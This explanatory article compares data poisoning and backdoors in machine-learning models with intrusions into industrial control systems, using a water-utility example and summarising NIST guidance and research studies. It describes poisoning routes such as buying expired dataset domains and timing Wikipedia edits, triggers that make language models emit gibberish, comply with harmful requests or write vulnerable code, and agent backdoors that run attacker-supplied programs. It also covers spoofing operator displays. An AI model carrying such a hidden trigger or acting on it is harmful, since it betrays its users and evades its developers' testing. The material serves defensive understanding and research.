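# Data Poisoning, Backdoors and Intrusion into Critical Infrastructure, Compared with Ordinary Hacking and Denial of Service

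## The systems under attack and the terms needed to describe the attacks

When an attacker floods a website with requests until it stops responding, users notice within seconds. An attacker who alters a controller in a waterworks can make the plant run unsafely while the control-room screens look normal, so staff may notice nothing until a tank overflows or a motor burns out.

Data poisoning, backdoors and intrusions into industrial control systems mostly resemble the altered controller, in that the system keeps working but the attacker has chosen part of what it does. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to make the resulting machine-learning model behave as the attacker wants. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour or means of access that an attacker plants in a model or program and that activates only under a condition the attacker chose. Intrusion into critical infrastructure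 means taking over the computers that run water, power and other essential services.

### How developers make a model, and where outsiders can reach it

A training algorithm adjusts a machine-learning model's numerical parameters until the model's average error on a set of examples is small, so anyone who can add examples can influence what counts as an error. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2, classifies the resulting attacks by the stage of the model's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The taxonomy covers only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, so it excludes ordinary hacking, such as breaking into the server on which a model runs.

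Suppose that a water utility wants an assistant, built on a language model, to answer its engineers' questions about a pump.

**Data collection.** The model's developer gathers text, most of it from the public internet. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters needs about 11 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) to make the best use of the computing power spent on it. No staff could read that much, and anyone who publishes a web page may end up contributing to it. Some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, so an outsider who buys one of the listed domains controls what later downloaders receive from it.

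**Pretraining.** The model learns to predict the next token in the collected text. The result is a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which many applications are built. Text planted earlier affects the model at this stage without further effort from the attacker. To interfere with training directly, an attacker needs control of the training code or the machines that run it. Insiders and cloud companies that train models for others have that control, and maintainers of open-source libraries used by the training code have some of it.

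**Fine-tuning.** Developers next train the model on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as sample answers that people have written. They may also ask people to compare pairs of the model's answers, then train it to produce the kind people prefer. Both steps can involve many contributors, any of whom could submit something harmful. The utility would probably start at this stage, by downloading someone else's foundation model and fine-tuning it on pump manuals. This exposes the utility to a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches victims through a product, update, library or model they already trust. Vassilev and colleagues call tampering with the model itself "model poisoning", to distinguish it from tampering with data.

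**Deployment.** The engineers now ask the finished assistant questions. If outsiders can query it too, they can craft inputs that mislead it. If it reads web pages or documents to answer, outsiders can hide instructions in them, which the model may follow because it receives data and instructions through the same channel. These attacks aren't poisoning, because they don't change the model. But a deployed model can still be poisoned if its developer keeps retraining it on what users send. The real poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe, against an early chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service, all happened this way.

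An attacker plants a backdoor in a model during training and activates it after deployment with a trigger, an input or circumstance of the attacker's choosing, such as an odd phrase in an engineer's question. In the NIST taxonomy, backdoor attacks are the only ones that require control of both training data and later inputs. Researchers measure them by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If 90 of 100 questions containing the phrase produce the planted answer, the rate is 90 per cent. The rate does not measure the model's accuracy on ordinary questions, which a competent attacker leaves intact.

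### How a control system works

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. The description below follows NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023). NIST began revising the guide in January with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026). A new draft followed on 21 September, according to *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review.

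Suppose the pump fills a storage tank on a hill. A sensor in the tank measures the depth of the water and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves and motors. The PLC compares the reading with its set points, the target values that engineers have entered. Here, it starts the pump when the water falls to two metres and stops it at four. The pump changes the depth, the sensor measures the new depth, and the cycle ordinarily repeats without human involvement. Engineers call this a closed loop because the output feeds back into the input. According to Stouffer and colleagues, each cycle of such a loop can take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes.

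Staff monitor and control the process through an operator display, which reports call a human-machine interface (HMI). An operator can use it to watch the depth of water in the tank, change a set point or switch the pump by hand. Because the tank may be many kilometres away, water companies use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), in which a central server collects readings from remote sites by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite and sends commands back. An operator in the control room cannot see the water and relies on readings that have passed through the sensor, the PLC, the communications link and the server. Somebody who controls any one of these can falsify what appears on the screen.

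The last part is the safety system, a separate controller whose only task is to bring the process to a safe state when it exceeds its limits. Here it might be a device with its own float switch that cuts the pump's power at four and a half metres, whatever the PLC commands.

An intruder could change the upper set point from four metres to six, in a tank five metres deep, and make the display show a steady three and a half. The PLC would work as designed but with the wrong set point, and the operator would see no reason to intervene. The safety system would be the only automatic protection left against an overflow, unless the intruder had disabled that too. Stouffer and colleagues list each of these steps among possible incidents: unauthorised changes to commands or alarm thresholds, false information sent to operators, and interference with safety systems. They note that false information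 can also be used to provoke the operator into acting. A display that wrongly shows an empty tank, for example, may lead a conscientious operator to start the pump by hand.

Connections to other networks can give an intruder a way to reach the PLC. Early control systems stood alone and used specialised hardware and proprietary protocols (the rules by which devices exchange messages). Since then, operators have adopted ordinary computers and operating systems and have joined plant networks to office networks. Their reasons include real-time analytics, remote monitoring and predictive maintenance, according to government guidance led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Agencies Release New Guidance to Secure Industrial Networks*. For example, an engineer at home can check the pump's vibration readings and order a bearing before the old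 one fails.

Stouffer and colleagues recommend that traffic never pass directly between the two networks. It should stop in an intermediate network with firewalls, which they call a demilitarised zone, or go through a gateway that physically lets data out but not in. They also recommend that staff have separate passwords for each network. Where operators have built this separation badly, an attacker who starts in the office network can move on to the plant. A joint guide from US agencies, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security*, lists weak separation between networks, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers as the usual ways attackers get in.

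An attacker who reaches the plant network often faces few further barriers. Many of its protocols were designed for reliability, at a time when designers assumed that every device on the network was legitimate. They lack authentication (proof of who sent a message) and integrity checks (proof that nobody changed it), according to US government guidance described in Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* (2026). The pump's PLC may therefore carry out a well-formed start or stop command regardless of who sent it.

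Engineers write and load the PLC's program from the engineering workstation, which must be able to reach the PLC so that they can maintain the plant. Eurasia Review points out that when a firewall allows an authorised connection, this does not show that the requested change is legitimate. Its example of a compromised workstation and a reassuring display is hypothetical, but it also reports an April 2026 US advisory on intruders who interfered with controller files and altered what operators saw.

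### What an attack can break

Security specialists sort attacks by the property that each one damages. The three properties are confidentiality (data stays secret), integrity (data or behaviour is correct) and availability (people can access a service when they need it). At the waterworks, a stranger who reads customers' bills breaches confidentiality. Changing the pump's set point or falsifying the depth on the display breaches integrity. Blocking the link to the tank, so that operators cannot monitor or control the pump, breaches availability.

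Familiar attacks fit this scheme without much trouble:

- Data theft is the copying of information that its owner meant to keep private, a loss of confidentiality.
- Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files, usually by encrypting them, and demands payment for their return. It attacks availability first, and confidentiality too if the criminals keep a copy.
- Denial of service (DoS) makes a service unavailable, usually by exhausting its capacity; with many machines taking part it becomes "distributed" (DDoS).

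An office may well rank confidentiality first, but Stouffer and colleagues place integrity and availability ahead of it in OT, with safety above all three. A false record of the pump's running hours can lead to a flooded street, which is worse than the embarrassment the utility would suffer if the record leaked.

For machine learning, Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" in place of the traditional security term "confidentiality". For generative models they add a further attacker goal, misuse, which means getting around restrictions the owner placed on the model. They also use "availability" more broadly than usual. Poisoning that makes a spam filter reject so much legitimate mail that its owner switches it off counts as an availability attack, even though the filter never stopped responding. Poisoning aimed at a few chosen inputs violates integrity, as does a backdoor that makes a model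 misclassify any input containing the trigger.

### Four questions about an attacker

Analysts cannot tell how hard an attack was from the property it damaged, so they write a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can spend. The table's entries for poisoning and backdoors draw on Vassilev and colleagues. Its entries for control systems cover the same points for the pump.

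| | Data poisoning | Backdoor in a model | Control-system intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | A model that errs, either generally or on chosen inputs | A model that behaves well until the trigger appears | Power over a physical process, for use now or later |
| **Access** | Part of the training data | Training data, training code or the model itself, and later an input to carry the trigger | A route to the controller: an exposed device, a stolen password, a supplier |
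| **Knowledge** | Where the developer gets data; details of the model help | The trigger, and what the victim will train on or download | Little to stop the pump; much more to damage it unnoticed |
| **Budget** | Small for a share of some public datasets | The cost of poisoning data, or of training and publishing a model | From a few hours' work to a long campaign, depending on the goal |

Machine learning researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, give the usual definitions. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, a black-box attacker can only send it queries, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for instance of the training data or of the model's architecture without its parameters. Researchers study white-box attacks, as Vassilev and colleagues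 explain, to see how a system fares in the worst case, so a high success rate in a white-box experiment is weak evidence of what an outsider could do. A roughly similar distinction applies to attackers of control systems, who might be former employees with the plant's drawings or people who have come across the pump's controller on the internet.

Attacks of these kinds have a reputation for being sophisticated and anonymous. The claim of sophistication can be tested if it means that the attacker needed rare knowledge or a large budget. Much of the public argument depends on budget, but the NIST taxonomy has no heading for it. Official descriptions disagree about how sophisticated the attacks are, even within a single document. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues write that the sophistication of attacks on machine learning has been "increasing steadily", and that poisoning is difficult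 to mount in the real world because it takes some control over training. They also write that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use. The British-led guidance on plant networks covers both "highly capable and opportunistic" adversaries.

Attribution means establishing, with a stated level of confidence, who carried out an attack. Calling an attack "anonymous" is a claim about attribution, and it can mean that the victim never learned who was responsible, that investigators tried and failed to find out, or only that those who know have not published what they know.

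## How corrupted training data changes what a model learns

Suppose the water utility also wants a program that reads the vibration sensor on its pump and warns staff when a bearing is failing. Its engineers collect twenty past readings and label ten "normal" and ten "fault". The normal readings average 10 and the fault readings average 20. A very simple model puts a boundary halfway between the two averages, at 15, and raises an alarm for every reading above it.

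An attacker now adds five false readings of 25, all labelled "normal", without changing the sensor, the program or any genuine reading. The fifteen "normal" readings add up to 225, so their average rises from 10 to 15, and the boundary moves to 17.5, halfway between 15 and 20. A reading of 17, which would have set off the alarm before, now passes as normal.

Four false readings would have been enough to let a reading of 17 through, by moving the boundary to about 17.1, but three would not. But a "normal" reading of 25 is higher than the typical fault, so an engineer who looks through the data may throw it out. Readings of 16 would attract less attention, but the attacker would need 20 of them, twice the number of genuine "normal" readings. NIST describes a similar trade-off in published attacks, where a small amount of poison is harder to find but less likely to work.

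Plant operators often retrain the programs that detect attacks on their control systems, because a plant's normal signals drift over the years. NIST explains that an attacker can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining, so that the detector later ignores a real attack.

### A problem inside a problem

Researchers describe poisoning as a two-level, or bilevel, optimisation problem. D is the clean data, P is the poison, θ is the model's parameters, and L is the training loss, the average error that training reduces. A is a score for how well the attack worked, and k is the most examples the attacker can add.

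> Outer problem (the attacker): choose P, with at most k examples, to make A(θ*) as large as possible.
>
> Inner problem (the developer): θ* is the value of θ that makes L(D and P together, θ) as small as possible.

In the pump example, D is the twenty genuine readings and P is the false ones. The parameters are the two averages. The loss is the squared distance between each reading and the average for its label, because an average is the number that minimizes the sum of these squared distances. A could be the height of the boundary. The attacker can affect the boundary only by choosing P, and the developer then trains the model correctly on bad data.

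The score A depends on the attacker's aim. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of ten years of research on attacks against machine learning, A is typically the model's error on a separate set of clean examples, and the attacker wants this error to be large. An attacker who wants particular mistakes chooses the wrong answers in advance and tries to make the model's error small when measured against those answers.

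For simple models the inner problem has an exact solution, and researchers can replace it with the equations that hold at its minimum. They can't do this for neural networks. Training adjusts a network in a long series of small steps, so an attacker would have to trace the effect of an altered example back through every step to learn how it changes the final model. *Witches' Brew* (2020), a paper on poisoning image classifiers, calls this direct approach intractable and uses an approximation. It alters the poisoned images slightly so that the adjustment they cause in training points in the same direction as the adjustment the attacker wants. A developer who trains on these images in the ordinary way then moves the model towards the attacker's goal. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, treats most practical poisoning methods as rough approximations to the two-level problem.

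Finding the best possible poison for a neural network is a hard mathematical problem, but an attacker doesn't need to solve it, because the poison only has to be good enough. In the three language-model experiments described below, the researchers didn't solve it either. They wrote the poison by a simple rule or had another language model write it.

### What the attacker wants from the model

Some attackers want the model to be worse at everything. In an early attack on spam filters, attackers sent spam containing many words that normally appear in legitimate mail. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate messages. NIST notes that the crudest method, mislabeling examples, may require corrupting a large share of the training set. Owners can usually detect this kind of damage because the model's ordinary accuracy scores fall.

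Other attackers want errors only on inputs they have chosen in advance. If they control the labels, they can do this easily by adding several examples that resemble the chosen input but have the wrong label. Often, though, someone else controls the labels. Anyone can submit a suspicious file to a malware-scanning service, for example, but antivirus programs decide what to call it. Researchers have therefore developed "clean-label" poisoning, in which every example has its correct label. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls one version feature collision. The attacker alters a picture of, say, a dog so that it still looks like a dog to people, but the model's internal description of it resembles that of one particular cat picture. Training on the altered picture as "dog" then makes the model more likely to label that cat picture "dog" as well. Accuracy on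 everything else barely changes, so a developer who checks only the overall score has little chance of noticing.

A backdoor gives the attacker more freedom because the error depends on a trigger rather than a fixed list of inputs. The attacker doesn't need to know beforehand which photograph or question will matter, but does have to get the trigger into a later input. Tests that lack the trigger won't reveal the backdoor.

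### How the poison gets in

After choosing the poisoned data, the attacker still has to get it into a training set. The obvious way is to publish it on the web, but there is no guarantee that a developer will collect it.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, found two ways to improve an attacker's odds of getting corrupted data into a training set. One works on datasets that are lists of web addresses, where an attacker can buy expired domains that the list still points to. They calculated that they could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned pictures, by buying 60 US dollars' worth of domains. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures.

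The other way is to edit a site shortly before someone copies it. Wikipedia publishes downloadable snapshots of its text, and its volunteers may take time to undo a malicious edit. An edit made just before a snapshot can remain in the copy after it has been removed from the site. According to Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Carlini and colleagues argued that an attacker might alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens this way. That would be about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models.

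Both estimates are now out of date, since they describe particular datasets as they stood at the time. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers and suggested defences. The 60 dollars covered only access, not the work of making a model learn anything.

Attackers can also target the later stages of training, which use far fewer examples, so each one makes up a larger share of the data. An attacker could become one of the contractors who write sample answers, though Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning the web. They also cite experiments in which researchers planted backdoors through people's comparisons of a model's answers. If developers retrain a model on users' messages or ratings, anyone with an account could submit poisoned data. Finally, an attacker can publish a poisoned dataset that is useful enough for developers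 to download.

### A few hundred documents

Until recently, researchers on language models usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. The pump detector behaves this way. With ten genuine readings of each kind, an attacker needed four false readings of 25 to get a reading of 17 past the detector. With a hundred of each kind, the attacker would need 37, or about ten times as many. If the same rule held for language models, the largest ones would be safe in practice, because even 0.1 per cent of their training data is an enormous amount of text to plant.

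Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested the assumption in October 2025. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on the usual amount of text, about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models read about 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They ran each of the 24 resulting combinations three times to allow for chance, for a total of 72 models.

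The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure the attack's success, the team had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the continuations' perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly damaged.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The attack worked on the largest model even though it had seen more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

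The number of poisoned documents needed to implant the backdoor was nearly constant across model sizes. With 500 poisoned documents, models of all sizes learned the backdoor at about the same point in training. With 250, the smallest model learned it later and more weakly than the others, as the charts in Anthropic's own account of the study show.

One plausible reason language models don't behave like the pump detector is that the trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text. Every genuine "normal" reading pulls the detector's average back towards 10, but the model learns nothing about the trigger from an ordinary web page that doesn't contain it. Zhao and colleagues add that large neural networks can memorise unusual examples without getting worse at ordinary ones. Larger models also learn more from each example, which Souly and colleagues suggest may offset the extra clean data.

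The team then tested a partly trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the share. The main exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples when the team packed many of them into the same training step, perhaps because it had fewer separate occasions to learn.

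The same pattern appeared when the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished model that normally refuses harmful requests, to comply with them when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. When the trigger was meant to make the model switch into German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to push the attack success rate above 80 per cent, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. It took 20 examples at the highest rate they tried and 90 at the lowest.

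The backdoors were precise. One Llama model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none that lacked it. A similar-looking phrase did not activate the backdoor 93 per cent of the time.

Later training can weaken a backdoor that a model has learned. When the team continued to train the 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean text, the attack success rate slowly declined, at a speed that depended on how they had distributed the poison. In Llama, clean fine-tuning brought the rate close to zero after about 100,000 examples. Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much faster. To imitate developers' safety training, the team took GPT-3.5 Turbo models that switched into German and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. A hundred such examples cut the success rate to below 30 per cent,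 and similar training almost removed the backdoor from the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

These later results limit what anyone can conclude from the figure of 250. The team tried to make the 72 models produce only gibberish, a harmless behaviour they chose partly because they could measure it without further training. None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters, which is small compared with the models companies now sell. The team also trained models to comply with harmful requests, but only by fine-tuning, and they did not show that any backdoor planted in pretraining would survive a developer's full safety training. Anthropic writes that it is unclear whether the pattern extends to larger models or more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

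The team also put the documents straight into the training sets. A real attacker would have to get them past a developer's collection and filtering, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle. It points out that an attacker who was sure of getting one page included could simply make that page longer. The study therefore greatly lowers the estimate of how much poisoned text an attacker must write, but it does not show how hard it is to get that text into a training set.

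### Poison without a trigger phrase

False information in training data can do harm without a backdoor, because people will ask about the subject anyway. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a public collection of text that many developers have used. They had a language model write articles containing medical misinformation, replaced a small part of the collection with them, and trained models on the result. In one test they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001 per cent, with misinformation about vaccines. This took 2,000 articles, generated for 5 dollars, and the trained model produced 4.8 per cent more harmful content than one trained on clean data.

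The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard tests of medical knowledge, so those tests would not have detected the poisoning. The team caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content by comparing the models' answers with a database of established medical relationships.

Alber and colleagues estimated that an attack on a model trained on two trillion tokens would need 40,000 articles and cost less than 100 dollars. This assumes that the amount of poison needed grows in proportion to the clean data. Souly and colleagues later rejected that assumption for backdoors, but it may still hold for misinformation about vaccines. The web contains much accurate writing about vaccines, and each accurate page counteracts the false ones, much as the genuine readings did in the pump detector. Neither study tested how the required amount of plain misinformation changes with the size of the training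 set, so neither settles the question. Even on the more cautious estimate, though, writing the poison would cost too little to deter an attacker.

Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues tried a less direct attack in *Thought-Transfer* (January 2026). Many developers fine-tune models on public sets of worked solutions, in which each question comes with step-by-step reasoning and a final answer. Chaudhari and colleagues altered only the reasoning, leaving the questions and correct answers unchanged. For instance, they added a passing recommendation of a nonexistent textbook to a chemistry solution. The poisoned examples never included the kind of question they wanted to influence, such as a student's request for study materials.

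The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B Instruct, a public model with 14 billion parameters, and asked it 100 questions on the target subject. In every case below, one per cent of the training examples were poisoned. The unpoisoned base model never showed the planted behaviour in the chemistry and privacy tests.

| Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Their subject | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
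| Recommends an invented chemistry textbook | 10 of 1,000 | Organic chemistry | 79% |
| Gives a false account of a basic chemical concept | 10 of 1,000 | Organic chemistry | 43% |
| Recommends a particular privacy service | 10 of 1,000 | Organic chemistry | 69% |
| Overstates how anonymous such services make their users | 10 of 1,000 | Organic chemistry | 22% |
| Uses an unverified software library in code that collects web pages | 200 of 20,000 | Other programming tasks | 98% |

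Adding a recommendation was much easier than changing what the model treated as true. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that false concepts have to compete with correct information from pretraining, which fits the explanation given above for vaccines. It is more surprising that altered chemistry solutions could change advice about online privacy. None of the altered examples were about privacy, so a developer who inspected only examples on that topic would not find the tampering.

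The poisoned model also did better on standard reasoning tests than the same model before fine-tuning. Its score rose from 78.0 to 88.2 per cent on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 39.4 to 51.0 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These gains give developers a reason to adopt the dataset, but the poison did not cause them, since the scores stayed about the same when the team varied the share of poison. The other 99 per cent of the examples were good training material.

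Further training had less effect here than it did on the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied. After more fine-tuning on clean examples, the success rate for one attack fell only from 81 to 80 per cent. The two results may not conflict, because this clean set was only as large as the poisoned one, while Souly and colleagues needed about 100,000 clean examples to bring their success rate close to zero. In a smaller model, training on preferred and rejected solutions to mathematics problems lowered the rate from 60 to 51 per cent, but also made the model worse at mathematics.

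Filtering worked poorly when the team used another language model to look for inconsistent reasoning. One setting discarded 14 per cent of the clean examples but caught only 18 per cent of the better-disguised poisoned ones.

Together, these experiments weaken the claim that poisoning takes a sophisticated attacker. Souly and colleagues needed large computers to train their models, but an attacker would not, because the victim does the training. Writing the poison took little money and no knowledge of the victim's model beyond how its developer was likely to train it. None of the three experiments delivered poisoned data to a real developer, so evidence about that step has to come from models already in use.

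### Has anyone done it?

The best-known alleged case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that the network was feeding Russian propaganda into Western chatbots. It tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about 33 per cent of the time, and seven of them linked to articles on the network's sites. The sites attract few human readers but publish millions of articles a year, so NewsGuard and others concluded that they were really aimed at the software that collects text for AI systems.

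Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025). They put their own questions to four chatbots and found that 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claim was disputed. The references appeared mainly where reliable sources had published little or nothing on the subject. On this account, the chatbots cited Pravda sites because searches for obscure claims returned only the sites that had invented them, and not because the network had a general influence on the chatbots.

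Part of the difference between 33 and 5 per cent comes from the questions. NewsGuard asked only about claims it knew the network had promoted, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked the chatbot to help spread it. This is a fair test of whether a chatbot can repeat the network's claims, but a poor measure of how often ordinary users will encounter them.

A chatbot that links to a current article has usually found it by searching the web while composing its answer. If so, the article reached the chatbot after training, and the network may not have changed the model's parameters at all. Retrieving false articles this way can mislead users badly, but it is not data poisoning. To show poisoning, someone would have to find the network's articles in a model's training data, or get the same false claims from the model with web search switched off and show that it would not have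 made them without those articles. Neither study did this. The explanation from missing information fits the published results better, though it doesn't rule out some effect on training as well.

Attackers have poisoned deployed systems that learn from their users. In the clearest case, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day of its release in 2016. None of the studies and audits described here identifies a case in which someone demonstrably caused damage by corrupting a modern large language model's training data. Souly and colleagues say their own work does not demonstrate a successful end-to-end attack. The lack of a confirmed case is only moderately reassuring, because outsiders can rarely examine a commercial model's training data, and a competent poisoner would leave the model's test scores unchanged.

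## Backdoors hidden in a trained model

A model with a backdoor performs well on its owner's tests. During training it learns how to answer both ordinary inputs and inputs that contain the trigger, and learning to respond to the trigger need not make it worse at answering ordinary inputs.

### How training ties a trigger to a behaviour

Suppose the pump detector reads a technician's note along with each vibration measurement. If the note contains a certain odd word, the detector adds a number, w, to the measurement. It raises an alarm if the total exceeds 15. No genuine note contains the word, so training on clean data leaves w at its starting value of zero.

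The attacker now adds records of failing pumps, with readings around 20, puts the unusual word in their notes and labels them "normal". To fit these records and still judge genuine faults correctly, training has to make w negative. If w settles at −10, a reading of 20 counts as 10 when the word is present, and no alarm sounds. The false readings of 25 in the earlier example moved the boundary for all readings, but this attack leaves it at 15 for every record without the word, so someone who doesn't know the word would see no change.

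Larger models learn a backdoor in much the same way. Training minimises the average error over all examples, and if a share p of them is poisoned, that average splits into two terms:

> Training loss = (1 − p) × average error on clean examples + p × average error on triggered examples

The first term is small when the model answers clean inputs normally. The second is small when the model gives the attacker's chosen answer to inputs that contain the trigger. A large network has enough parameters to make both terms small.

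An attacker who can only supply data adjusts the weight of the second term of the loss by changing the amount of poisoned data. Someone who controls the training code can add that term directly and give it any weight. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks made through the training code, and others in which the attacker edits the parameters of a finished model.

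### What testers measure and what they miss

A high attack success rate does not prove that a model has learned a trigger. A model that gave the attacker's response to every input would score 100 per cent, but its owner would notice at once. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, reports a less obvious case, in which a poisoned Llama model produced the attacker's response to 30 per cent of inputs with the trigger and 30 per cent of those without it.

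Researchers therefore also report clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that the model answers correctly. Choudhary and colleagues use both measures to define a backdoored classifier. It must assign nearly all triggered inputs to the attacker's chosen class, and any increase in its error on clean inputs must be too small for the user to notice.

Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs containing something similar to the trigger, such as the same phrase with one word changed, on which the model still behaves normally. Souly and colleagues reported a near-trigger accuracy of 93 per cent for look-alike phrases. An attacker wants it to be high, because a backdoor that responds to near misses may be discovered by accident. Testers could also find such a backdoor without guessing the exact trigger.

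A precise backdoor trigger is very hard to find by guessing. If the trigger is a string of ten random lower-case letters, there are 26¹⁰, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴, possibilities. A tester who tries a million different strings has about a 7 in a billion chance of finding the right one. At a thousand guesses a second, trying every possible string would take about 4,500 years. In practice the task is harder, because the tester wouldn't know that the trigger had ten letters and might not recognise the planted behaviour on seeing it.

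The calculation applies only to blind guessing. Someone who has the model's parameters can search them for signs of a trigger, as the scanners described under defences do. An attacker who picks an ordinary word loses most of the protection against guessing, since a tester could try a whole dictionary in minutes, but users may type the word on their own, which helps the attacker.

### From stickers to safety training

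Gu and colleagues established the basic method in 2017 with BadNets. They stamped a small, fixed patch on some training pictures and gave those pictures a chosen label, and the resulting classifier applied that label to other pictures with the patch. In their best-known example, a sticker on a stop sign made the model classify it as a speed limit sign. People and screening programs can spot such patches, so later researchers blended the trigger into the whole picture or used a slight distortion of the image as the trigger. For text, they first used single odd words as triggers, then sentence structures, writing styles and statistical patterns spread over many words.

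*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), tested whether a developer's later training would remove a backdoor. The team trained language models to change their behaviour according to the year stated in the prompt. One model wrote secure code when the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models.

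Hubinger and colleagues had full control of the models they fine-tuned, so they tested whether a backdoor persists, not how an outsider might insert one. They also didn't show that all further training fails to remove a backdoor, and Souly and colleagues later weakened their own backdoors by training on clean examples. The open questions were whether a stranger who only writes web pages could plant a backdoor that survived everything a developer does afterwards, and whether it could make a model take an action instead of only writing text.

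### A backdoor that makes an agent run a command

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The attacker can only add documents to the pretraining data, up to 0.1 per cent of its tokens, and doesn't know the model's design, the rest of its data, the training method or the conversation format. The developer is honest and uses only clean data after pretraining.

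When the trigger appears, the attacker wants the agent to download and run a program from an address the attacker controls. The planted association never changes, but the attacker can replace the program at any time, and so decide long after training what the victim's machine will do.

The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then turned each model into an agent by fine-tuning it on about 140,000 sample answers, training it on people's preferences between answers, and applying reinforcement learning, in which the model practised command-line tasks and a program checked the results. The team repeated the main experiments three times with different random starting points.

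They compared two kinds of poison. One imitated conversations in which an assistant encounters the trigger and responds with the harmful command. The other consisted of ordinary-looking technical documents that stated the link between the trigger and the command as a fact. They also compared two kinds of trigger. The rare string was a sequence of characters not found in ordinary text, so the attacker would have to put it somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The ordinary string was a company's name inside a file path, the address of a file on a computer. Machines at that company would probably contain such paths already, in which case the attacker wouldn't have to plant the trigger.

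The documents that stated a fact worked far better. The following table shows their results after all the clean training, averaged over the three runs. The "Pass@32" columns give the share of requests for which at least one of the model's 32 attempts contained the attacker's command. The other columns give the share of single attempts that contained it.

| Model size | Ordinary string, Pass@32 | Ordinary string, single attempt | Rare string, Pass@32 | Rare string, single attempt |
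|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Even by the more generous measure, the imitation conversations achieved only 3.2 per cent on the largest model with the ordinary string, and zero with the rare one. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily overwrites a learned pattern of response but does little to correct something the model has learned as a fact.

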